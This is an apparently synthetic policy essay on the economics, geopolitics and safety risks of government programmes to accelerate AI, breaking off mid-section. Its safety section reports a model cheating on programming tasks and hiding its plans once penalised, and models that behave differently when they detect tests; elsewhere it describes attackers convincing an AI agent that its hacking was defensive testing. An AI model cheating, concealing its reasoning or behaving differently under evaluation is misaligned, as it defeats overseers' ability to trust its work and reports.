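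Brynjolfsson offers more immediate evidence. He calculates that American productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). Official statisticians cut their count of new jobs that year from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing, so each worker must have produced more. But one year of productivity data is noisy, and The Decoder noted that some of the growth could come from building data centres rather than using AI.

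### Thirteen dollars for every dollar

Research has large spillovers. Rivals copy new products, customers get more value than they pay for, and later inventors build on the ideas. These benefits are too hard to add up one by one, so *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) estimates them for the whole economy.

They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. Every later invention arrives a year late, so the country is permanently one year of growth poorer. The return on research is then:

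benefit per dollar = (g ÷ r) ÷ s

The calculation assumes that income per person grows by 1.8 per cent a year, that research spending is 2.7 per cent of GDP, and that the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less, is 5 per cent. On these figures, each dollar spent on research returns $13.30 in benefits. In a $30 trillion economy, a one-year pause in research would save about $810 billion once and cost about $540 billion a year from then on.

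This calculation is too generous because it counts all growth in income per person as a benefit of research. If the benefits take ten years to arrive, the return falls to $8.10. If companies must also buy new equipment to use the new ideas, it falls to between $4 and $5.30. Counting longer lives or better products raises it, sometimes above $20. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative average.

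A government deciding whether to spend more needs the return on the next dollar, which is lower than the average if ideas get harder to find. Jones and Summers give a formula for this too. In the notation of the idea production function, it multiplies the average return by:

λ ÷ (1 + (λ + β − 1) × g ÷ r)

The next dollar returns about $5.60 with the λ of 3/4 and β of 2.4 used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Also including the cost of new equipment lowers the return to a little over $2. That is still a good investment, but it leaves much less room for waste than a return of $13.30.

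### Does this apply to AI?

The estimate covers all American research, public and private. It can't show the return on an extra dollar spent on AI, which is unusual because companies already spend so much on it. Epoch AI estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made capital investments of about $448 billion in 2025. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion in commitments is about 1 per cent of that.

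The spillover argument can hold even when private spending is high, because companies stop investing once more spending would be unprofitable, even if it would still benefit society. But competition can also push companies to spend too much. If two firms each spend billions to win the same customers, the winner may make large profits while the public gets a product only slightly better than it would have had anyway. Jones and Summers call this business stealing. Their economy-wide average accounts for it, but it could be much more common in AI than elsewhere.

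The case for public money is therefore strongest where spillovers are large and profits are small. The Protein Data Bank made AlphaFold possible, yet no company could have charged enough for access to justify decades of work on it. Public datasets, basic science and research on rare diseases fit this description. A commercial data centre mostly doesn't, although its neighbours may benefit if its owner pays for a new power line.

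Economists are cautiously positive about a much larger programme. Karger and colleagues asked them about a "Manhattan Project for AI" costing 0.4 per cent of GDP (about $120 billion) a year. The median economist thought it would raise annual growth by 0.2 percentage points by 2030, and 56 per cent supported it. If that extra growth began at once, GDP would be 0.2 per cent higher in the first year and 1 per cent higher in the fifth. The gains over five years would total 3 per cent of a year's GDP, against a cost of 2 per cent. The margin is thin because GDP also counts the chips and buildings the programme would buy. However, the economy would stay larger afterwards. A larger share of economists, 72 per cent, supported retraining workers who lose their jobs.

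### A treatment two years sooner

Suppose a new treatment will prevent 20,000 deaths a year once every patient who needs it can get it. If AI brings the treatment forward by two years, it saves 40,000 more lives. The gain is the same even if hospitals take a decade to adopt the treatment, as long as the pace of adoption doesn't change, because each stage comes two years earlier.

A government can take credit only for what its programme caused. If companies' own AI would have saved 18 of the 24 months, the programme accounts for the other six, or 10,000 lives. About one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches patients, so for a drug just entering trials the expected number of lives saved is 1,000. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million. Saving 1,000 lives is therefore worth $13 billion, or about $8 billion after discounting for a ten-year wait, so a single treatment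 could justify the Genesis Mission's entire $5 billion.

The two-year saving in the twelve-year drug development example is doubtful. AI would have to halve the four-year search for a molecule, since it can do much less about the eight years of trials and approval. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that making ideas easier to generate may just lengthen the queue for testing. Trials need volunteers, who are already hard to recruit, and AI could make recruitment harder by designing treatments for ever smaller groups of patients. Governments that want treatments sooner may therefore get more from paying for trials than from buying chips.

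Governments could also save lives without any new discoveries. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best malaria programmes prevent a death for several thousand dollars. Those programmes couldn't absorb $5 billion at that cost per death prevented, but they are a fairer baseline for the humanitarian argument than doing nothing.

### Bringing progress forward or changing its course

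In the Forethought essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord finds a gap in the cost-of-delay argument. He supposes that all progress, including in technology and institutions, happens a year earlier, which makes life at each date better than it would have been. But humanity will end one day, and the value of the one-year advance depends on whether that end also comes earlier.

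In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots quality of life over time and measures the value of a change as the area between the old curve and the new one. Suppose quality of life starts at 100, rises by one point a year, and reaches 149 in the 50th and final year. The value of a change is then the difference it makes to the sum of the yearly scores. If an asteroid ends the world on a fixed date, bringing progress forward by a year removes the year at 100 and adds one at 150, a gain of 50. If the world ends because people invent a fatal technology, they invent it a year sooner, so the year at 100 is lost without a year at 150 to replace it, a loss of 100.

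With these numbers, faster progress is worthwhile only if the chance that progress itself brings the end is below one in three. If life could become ten times as good as it is now, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, because the extra year at the end would be worth much more. Ord argues that people who praise faster progress have to address whether it would bring the end, and that historical evidence of rising living standards can't settle this. He doesn't say which ending is more likely, or that progress is bad.

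Most economic estimates avoid the problem by discounting the future. At an annual discount rate of 5 per cent, a loss a hundred years away counts for less than 1 per cent of its size, so Jones and Summers's estimate of the return would be almost the same if the world ended in 2126. Ord thinks this amounts to taking from later generations because present ones are impatient. One could reply that people alive today, including the 40,000 patients, have a claim on their own governments that people in the distant future don't. That is a serious moral position, but narrower than the claim that faster progress benefits humanity as a whole.

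The alternative is to speed up some technologies and not others, which changes the course of progress. A programme that brought forward only the treatment would do this, and the 40,000 lives it saved would still count in full. A programme that speeds up AI in general also brings forward whatever else AI makes possible, so its supporters have to subtract any added risk of catastrophe from its benefits. Ord's argument therefore favours AI for medicine over faster frontier models.

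### Public money and private profit

Critics object that governments are subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. Supporters can answer that much of the help, such as faster permits, costs taxpayers little, and that grants to universities and start-ups go to people who need the money. Neither point justifies loans or tax breaks for a company that would have built the same site without them. A government could require applicants to show what they would do without support, but applicants have an incentive to exaggerate their need.

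The public may also carry the losses while shareholders keep the gains. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, has long argued that a state that pays for risky innovation should share in the rewards. It could do this in several ways:

- **Equity.** The government takes shares in companies it supports. In August 2025 the United States took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already promised. A few big successes could pay for many failures, but a government that owns part of an AI company also has a financial reason to regulate it gently.
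- **Royalties.** Israel's innovation agency takes a few per cent of sales from products it has funded until the company repays the grant. At 5 per cent, a $100 million grant needs $2 billion of sales before interest. This suits a drug better than a general AI model, where it is hard to tell which sales came from the grant.
- **Guaranteed access.** The company reserves computing time for public researchers or agrees to a price limit on resulting medicines. The public benefits even if the company never makes a profit, provided the government enforces the terms. American law has let agencies force wider licensing of federally funded inventions since 1980, but by 2025 none had ever done so.

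Opponents reply that governments already share in success through taxes, but taxes are a poor substitute when profits end up abroad. Opponents also argue that tougher terms would drive away the best companies. That worry is reasonable for a start-up with other investors, but a company that refuses public money because of a 5 per cent royalty probably didn't need the money.

How the gains are shared matters more if AI advances quickly. Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between income from capital and income from work. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030. GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, so total pay would be almost the same and nearly all of the extra income would go to owners of capital.

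### Jobs lost before new ones appear

A software engineer who loses a job can't become an electrician in a month. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five workers in office, sales, management and professional jobs is unemployed in 2030. Wages in those jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other jobs are 34 per cent higher. In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

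The assumptions that produce large gains also produce large job losses, so a minister who promises the growth in the extreme scenario has to expect its job losses too. Speed makes the losses worse, because retirement and ordinary job changes can absorb a shift over 20 years much more easily than one over four.

Supporters reply that a richer country can afford to help displaced workers, and there is some evidence that such help works. An American wage insurance scheme topped up the pay of displaced workers who took worse-paid jobs. According to a study that Karger and colleagues cite, it shortened unemployment by more than three months and raised workers' total earnings by over $18,000. The scheme also paid for itself, but it helped workers in an economy with plenty of other jobs. Governments would also need to have such schemes running before mass layoffs began.

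### Borrowing and the risk of a slump

AI companies compete with other borrowers for money. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 per cent of all bonds issued by financially solid companies. The Bank thinks this demand may be raising interest rates around the world. If so, a policy that speeds up data centres also makes it slightly more expensive to build a hospital or buy a house. This effect, known as crowding out, comes mainly from private investment, so cutting public research grants would barely reduce it.

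The larger danger is that the investment suddenly stops. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. A fall in one company's value can then hurt its suppliers, lenders and shareholders at once. The Bank is also unsure how much of the investment will turn into profits.

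A slump would hurt governments even without AI programmes, by lowering tax revenue and slowing growth. Programmes can add to the damage, because a government that has lent to a data centre, promised to buy its output or taken shares in its owner loses money just when it needs to support the rest of the economy.

A slump would have some benefits for public research. Chips and experienced engineers would become cheaper, and a university that couldn't compete with AI companies for them in 2026 might be able to afford them. Governments can prepare for a slump by spending more on things that keep their value, such as scientific datasets, training and power lines that other customers can use, and less on chips that will be out of date within a few years whether or not the boom continues.

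## The case from rivalry and national independence

Governments also defend acceleration programmes on national security grounds, where politicians tend to treat two arguments as one. The first is that a country must lead in AI or a rival will. The second is that foreign powers can cut off or coerce a country that has no AI of its own. These arguments support different policies. South Korea could stop depending on foreign models without overtaking anyone, while the United States leads in AI and still depends on chips from Taiwan.

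### Lead, or the rival will

In *Winning the Race*, the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". China's State Council had already set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. President Xi has lately put more stress on keeping AI "under human control", a phrase he used in Washington in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

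The argument for leading depends on four assumptions: a lead brings lasting power, government programmes widen that lead, the rival is unwilling to slow down even if the leader does, and the leader is likely to use its power better than the rival would.

### A lead of a few months

The American lead over China is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match earlier scores of the best closed models. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. This is only a rough measure of the gap between the two countries, because companies in both may have better unreleased models.

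The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July test of an earlier model, Kimi K3, by British and American government institutes. The test was a simulated break-in to a company network, which had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28 or 29. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models.

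A few months' lead could matter a great deal in a war or a wave of cyberattacks, but it doesn't give a country lasting power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but the Soviet Union still built its own. AI could be different if it speeds up AI research so much that the leader pulls further ahead every month. Google DeepMind's internal index showed no such take-off by October 2026, but if one began, a three-month lead would matter far more than it does today.

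### Chips and copying

The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers, and China had about 15 per cent. The measured gap between the two countries in AI is much less than a year. A fivefold shortage of computing power might be expected to put China about a year behind, since the compute behind the largest training runs has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year. Copying probably explains much of the difference. Companies publish methods and release models that others can study. They can also train a model on a competitor's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025.

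American chip controls, which began in October 2022, have probably kept the gap from closing completely. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company was short of advanced chips, not money. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies were ordering few because they wanted to build their own. He thought Chinese chips were "probably many years behind". The same week, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

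These controls, however, would slow a rival down even if the United States built nothing faster, so they are not acceleration programmes.

Acceleration could widen the American lead over China in ability without lengthening it in time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models follow 4.4 months later. The closed models can therefore do tasks about 1.7 times as long as the open ones can. If American programmes doubled the speed of progress and Chinese companies still copied each advance after 4.4 months, the closed models could do tasks about three times as long. But Chinese models would also improve twice as fast, which would work against a policy meant to protect Americans from them.

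A lead in AI doesn't automatically protect against attacks either. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group spying on about 30 organisations. The group used Anthropic's own AI agent for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, after convincing the agent that it was testing the targets' defences. Tighter checks on American models would have helped more against this attack than another month's lead. Bessent's argument works better for finding and fixing security flaws, where defenders gain from having the best model first.

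### What the talks with China have produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

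*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise in 2024, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

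These promises could be useful even though none of them would slow either country's AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. By then each side could count the other's launchers from space. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a dangerous model or running a shopping app.

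Chinese officials are at least discussing the danger from AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

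There is no evidence that China would slow down if the United States did. But neither government is known to have offered the other a slowdown, so the claim that China would refuse one is also a guess.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Critics say politicians partly create the race by describing it as one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could make companies careless about safety and governments less willing to cooperate, even if nobody was racing. In a well-known Cold War example, American politicians warned in the late 1950s of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but it was already building missiles quickly, and the Soviet Union later built many more of its own.

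The two countries may be pursuing different goals. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet systems far beyond it. The Chinese government's AI Plus plan is mostly about spreading AI through the economy.

Supporters of the race argument reply that the competition is real whether or not anyone calls it a race. China set its 2030 goal before most American politicians took an interest in AI, and companies such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi, would want to beat OpenAI even if no president mentioned a race. This is hard to dispute for companies, but the critics are more persuasive about governments, which can choose what to give up for speed. A minister who believes the country will lose everything if it comes second will accept risks that a minister worried about market share would not.

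Many people outside China would still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, because the United States has elections, independent courts and a free press. Chinese models also censor political topics. But how much other countries benefit from an American lead depends on whether they may use American models, and events in June 2026 showed that this access can change quickly.

### Nineteen days in June

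On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the department apparently acted because a way round the safeguards had exposed the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses in allied countries lost them without warning. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Foreign customers got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

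Until then, the argument for independence had rested mostly on what might happen. The French president said Europe could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. One can reply that access returned within three weeks and that American companies want foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works.

Supporters of national AI programmes compare them with satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance. The comparison explains why allies want their own AI, but it understates the difficulty. A navigation satellite can stay useful for more than ten years, while a frontier model falls behind within months. Europe would have to keep training new models, and the cost of training each successor has been growing 2.4- to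 3.5-fold a year.

### Which dependencies South Korea removes

South Korea is a good test because its programme is unusually complete. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists it as one of a handful of places with working projects in computing, models and data.

The best-known result of South Korea's government AI programme so far is A.X K1, a language model that a group led by SK Telecom trained from scratch. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects, training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s. That is 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported for V3. Anyone may download the model and use it commercially.

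| Layer | Foreign dependence | How fast a cut-off would hurt | What the programme changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs them; Taiwan makes most of them | Over years, as installed chips age | Little yet, though a Korean chip designer, Rebellions, is in the A.X K1 group |
| Cloud | Amazon and other American companies | Within hours | More computing under Korean ownership |
| Models | American companies | Within hours | A fallback that Koreans can run themselves |
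| Staff | Better-paid jobs abroad | Over years | More training and projects at home, but the pay gap remains |
| Power | Imported fuel | Over weeks or months | Nothing |

The programme does most to reduce South Korea's dependence on foreign models and cloud services, which are also where a foreign government could act fastest. CNAS points out that building a national data centre only shifts a country's dependence from one part of the American supply chain to another. The shift is still useful. If Washington banned chip sales to South Korea, the H200s already there would keep running, whereas access to a foreign model can be withdrawn almost immediately. South Korea could also retaliate, because its companies make most of the specialised memory that Nvidia's chips need.

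A.X K1 would be a poor substitute for the best American models. CNAS found that every national model trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier. South Korea could instead have downloaded the Chinese model Kimi K3, which has more than five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and kept a copy. Training its own model gives the country engineers who know how to train one, a model that handles Korean better, and less reason to worry about hidden flaws in a Chinese product. It also protects the country if Chinese companies stop releasing their best models. Whether that protection justifies the cost depends mostly on how likely they are to stop, which nobody can estimate reliably.

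### What the money has bought elsewhere

The CNAS index counted one sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184 by June 2026, in 67 countries. About 59 per cent involve infrastructure such as data centres, 32 per cent involve models and 9 per cent involve data. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds. These totals include announced plans as well as money already spent, so they indicate ambition more reliably than results.

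Most of the projects still rely on foreign suppliers. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they adapted, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. But the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August.

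The UAE shows that a country can spend heavily on AI and still gain little independence. It has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the UAE first tried to work with both the United States and China. The United States restricted exports to the UAE in 2023 because of its links with Chinese companies, so the UAE cut back those links and came to rely more on Washington. It did gain bargaining power, because it now hosts American supercomputers and owns stakes in American companies.

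India has spent much less, and all the GPUs in its public scheme came from American firms. Yet hospitals and schools are starting to use Sarvam AI's models, and some rural patients can consult a doctor through WhatsApp in their own language. Joshi concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds strength in a few areas and relies on several partners for the rest.

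Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the cost of the parts that most countries could afford. Adapting an open model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars. Testing models and training people to run them costs tens of millions a year, and a secure national computing service for government and essential industries costs tens to low hundreds of millions. They advise using at least two suppliers, keeping a downloaded model as a fallback, and practising the switch to it. A hospital that had these arrangements in June would have had a worse assistant for three weeks rather than no assistant at all.

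American policy could one day limit both an ally's main supplier and its fallback, because the best open models are Chinese. In July there were reports that Washington might restrict access to them, though according to Mozilla it decided against a ban. A stored copy of a model would be harder to take away than a hosted service, provided the country has the chips to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3.

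Countries can also gain leverage from resources they already have. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* argues that power, water and land with planning permission are increasingly scarce, and that a government offering cheap electricity and tax breaks gives that leverage away. Britain's discounts for AI Growth Zones carry this risk.

### Pooling resources with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies carry out the largest training runs together. They would begin with a pilot, put in more money if it worked, and later merge their existing projects into it. Belfield thinks this would be safer, more secure, more legitimate and less threatening to rivals than a project run by one company or one country.

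It would also leave the United States in charge. An ally that paid 5 per cent of the cost could still lose access as suddenly as in June, unless a treaty guaranteed access or the ally held its own copy of the model. The US government would have a good reason to refuse an ally a copy, because each additional copy is another target for thieves.

Allies could pool their money without the United States, but they would struggle to reach the frontier. South Korea's AI budget for 2027, Britain's three 2026 commitments, Canada's computing strategy and the whole IndiaAI Mission come to roughly $12 billion, much of it spread over several years. Anthropic spends the same amount on compute and infrastructure in about four months.

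A shared fallback is much more realistic. If ten countries split the $500 million computing cost of one of today's leading training runs, each would pay $50 million. Experiments, salaries and failed attempts would multiply that several times, but a medium-sized government could still afford it. Each country could keep a copy of the model and run it under its own laws. The supercomputer that the Emirati company G42 is to build in India follows a similar principle, with Emirati money, American chips and Indian rules on data.

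The partners would still have to agree on where to build, whose companies get the contracts and who may use the result. EuroHPC has managed this by tying computing time to contributions. Joint projects can also run very late. The seven members of ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor about ten years later, but they now expect research to begin in 2034. If an AI project slipped by even two years, its model would be no better than those already available to download for free.

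## Whether moving faster makes AI more dangerous

Critics of acceleration argue that the methods for keeping AI under control need years of work, and that developing powerful AI sooner leaves less time for that work. If they are right, a programme that succeeds in speeding up AI can raise the chance of disaster. They mostly fear large AI-assisted attacks and the loss of human control over very capable systems, so the argument applies mainly to frontier models.

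### The evidence that safety is behind

Some people who hold this view have done safety research at leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving did so at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government. In June 2026 he told the podcast host Tom Reed that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. The leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling it. Irving thinks these plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

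Experiments give some reason for concern. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that cheated on programming tasks and wrote in its working notes that it planned to cheat. When they penalised the model for such notes, it learned to leave the plans out and carried on cheating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently once it is in use.

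These findings show that current methods are unreliable. They are weaker evidence that more time would help, because that depends on whether researchers can solve the problems by studying today's models.

The critics also want different policies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider superintelligence almost certain to kill everyone and call for a global ban on advanced AI (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A government could also do something milder and stop subsidising faster AI development.

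### Trading safety for speed

Developers may neglect safety even if none of them wants a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen in a simple model where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

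The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins with an AI that works
- 1 − e for a team that loses to a rival whose AI works, where e is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1
- 0 for everyone after a disaster

At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when:

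s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With a μ of 2, an enmity of 1 and five teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, with μ still at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
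|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with a μ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

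Surprisingly, teams are safest when nobody knows who is ahead. When everyone knows, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a government then helps the rival close half the gap, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.25.

Acceleration programmes can affect all these factors. A country that pays for its own frontier developer adds a team, and a president who calls for unchallenged dominance probably increases enmity. A joint project among allies would reduce the number of teams.

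The model assumes that safety always slows a team down, but in practice some safety work makes a product better, such as preventing an AI agent from deleting a company's files. Commenters on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the paper, raised this point and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they can't learn from a small accident or agree to slow down together.

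The model's most important omission for judging acceleration is time. Teams in the model give up safety to win, and safety doesn't improve with years of research. The model therefore supports the claim that close and hostile races make developers careless, but it can't be used to tell whether the world becomes more dangerous when every team speeds up equally.

### Would a leader slow down?

Supporters of acceleration can use the same model, because a team with a big enough lead can be completely safe and still stay ahead. A leading company could pause and use some of its lead for extra precautions, without waiting for a treaty or a new regulator. The pause would end when a competitor caught up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. A pause imposed by one government could push the work into military projects or less careful countries. A worldwide ban could avoid that, but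 it might become permanent.

Leads in AI are short. The United States is only months ahead of China, and Bostrom says it is unclear which company is ahead. Faster permits for every American company don't give any of them a longer lead over the others. Even a company with a year's lead might use the time to sell more products instead of slowing down. A government that wants the leader to slow down would have to make that a condition of its help, for example by giving priority access to electricity only to companies that agree in advance on when they would stop.

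### Spare hardware after a pause

Pausing could also make later progress more sudden. Suppose governments ban large training runs for three years, but chipmakers keep selling and the total stock of chips doubles every year. When the ban ends, a company could use eight times as much compute as before. The largest runs have normally taken about a year and a half to grow that much, but this increase would come all at once. Better algorithms could make the jump bigger. People would also have had less experience with intermediate models, whose smaller failures might have taught them what to fix. Bostrom warns that, in an extreme case, ordinary consumer hardware could become powerful enough to run dangerous models, and no government could control them.

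This is a good argument against a ban on training that leaves hardware alone, but a poor one for subsidising hardware. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, and every data centre a government brings forward adds to the stock of chips available when the ban ends. A government that thinks it may need a pause later should worry about building too many data centres now. The argument also has little bearing on ending subsidies, since companies would keep training models with the chips they had.

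### Growing out of danger

A more ambitious reply is that faster progress makes humanity safer in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop it as an economic model. (Leopold Aschenbrenner also runs an investment fund that bets on AI.) They start from the hazard rate, which is the yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and assume that it depends on the level of technology. The chance of surviving for ever is:

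survival = e^(−X), where X is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years

If technology stops advancing while there is still some yearly risk of catastrophe, a catastrophe is certain eventually. Civilisation can survive indefinitely only if later technology keeps making the world safer. In that case, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. If the risk during that period is 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation has a 90.5 per cent chance of surviving 100 years of it and a 95.1 per cent chance of surviving 50.

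Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that the danger should pass as society grows richer. Rich people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so a richer society gives up more consumption for safety. Even if each new technology is riskier than the last, the hazard rate can rise for a while and then fall. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have looked for it in pollution. In one simulation, civilisation has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. If the jump also caused a one-off extra risk of about 1.1 per cent, the gain would disappear.

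The result depends on several conditions:

- **Everything speeds up together.** Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on its own schedule while technology accelerates. The chance of survival can then fall to zero.
- **The danger comes from having a technology.** It may instead come from introducing it, as when a company switches on an untested AI. Faster progress then has no effect, or a good or bad one, depending on whether doing several risky things at once is more dangerous than doing them one after another.
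- **Governments respond well.** Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy strikes the best balance between consumption and safety. With bad policy, acceleration may increase the risk.
- **Extra consumption loses value quickly enough** for richer people to put safety first.

AI may fail the first two. Critics say safety research can't simply speed up along with computing. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, readers considered arguments by Wei Dai and Yudkowsky that safe AI needs more time than unsafe AI and gains less from extra compute. One reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years, when people who worry about AI usually think in decades. If one experiment teaches researchers how to make the next one safer, running both at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after the other.

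In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This counts against stopping all technological growth, but it doesn't show that AI is moving too slowly. They stress that they are not arguing against regulation, because in their model faster growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. A government that speeds up AI and removes safety rules loses that benefit.

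### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for higher living standards. In the first of his two models, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the trade-off.

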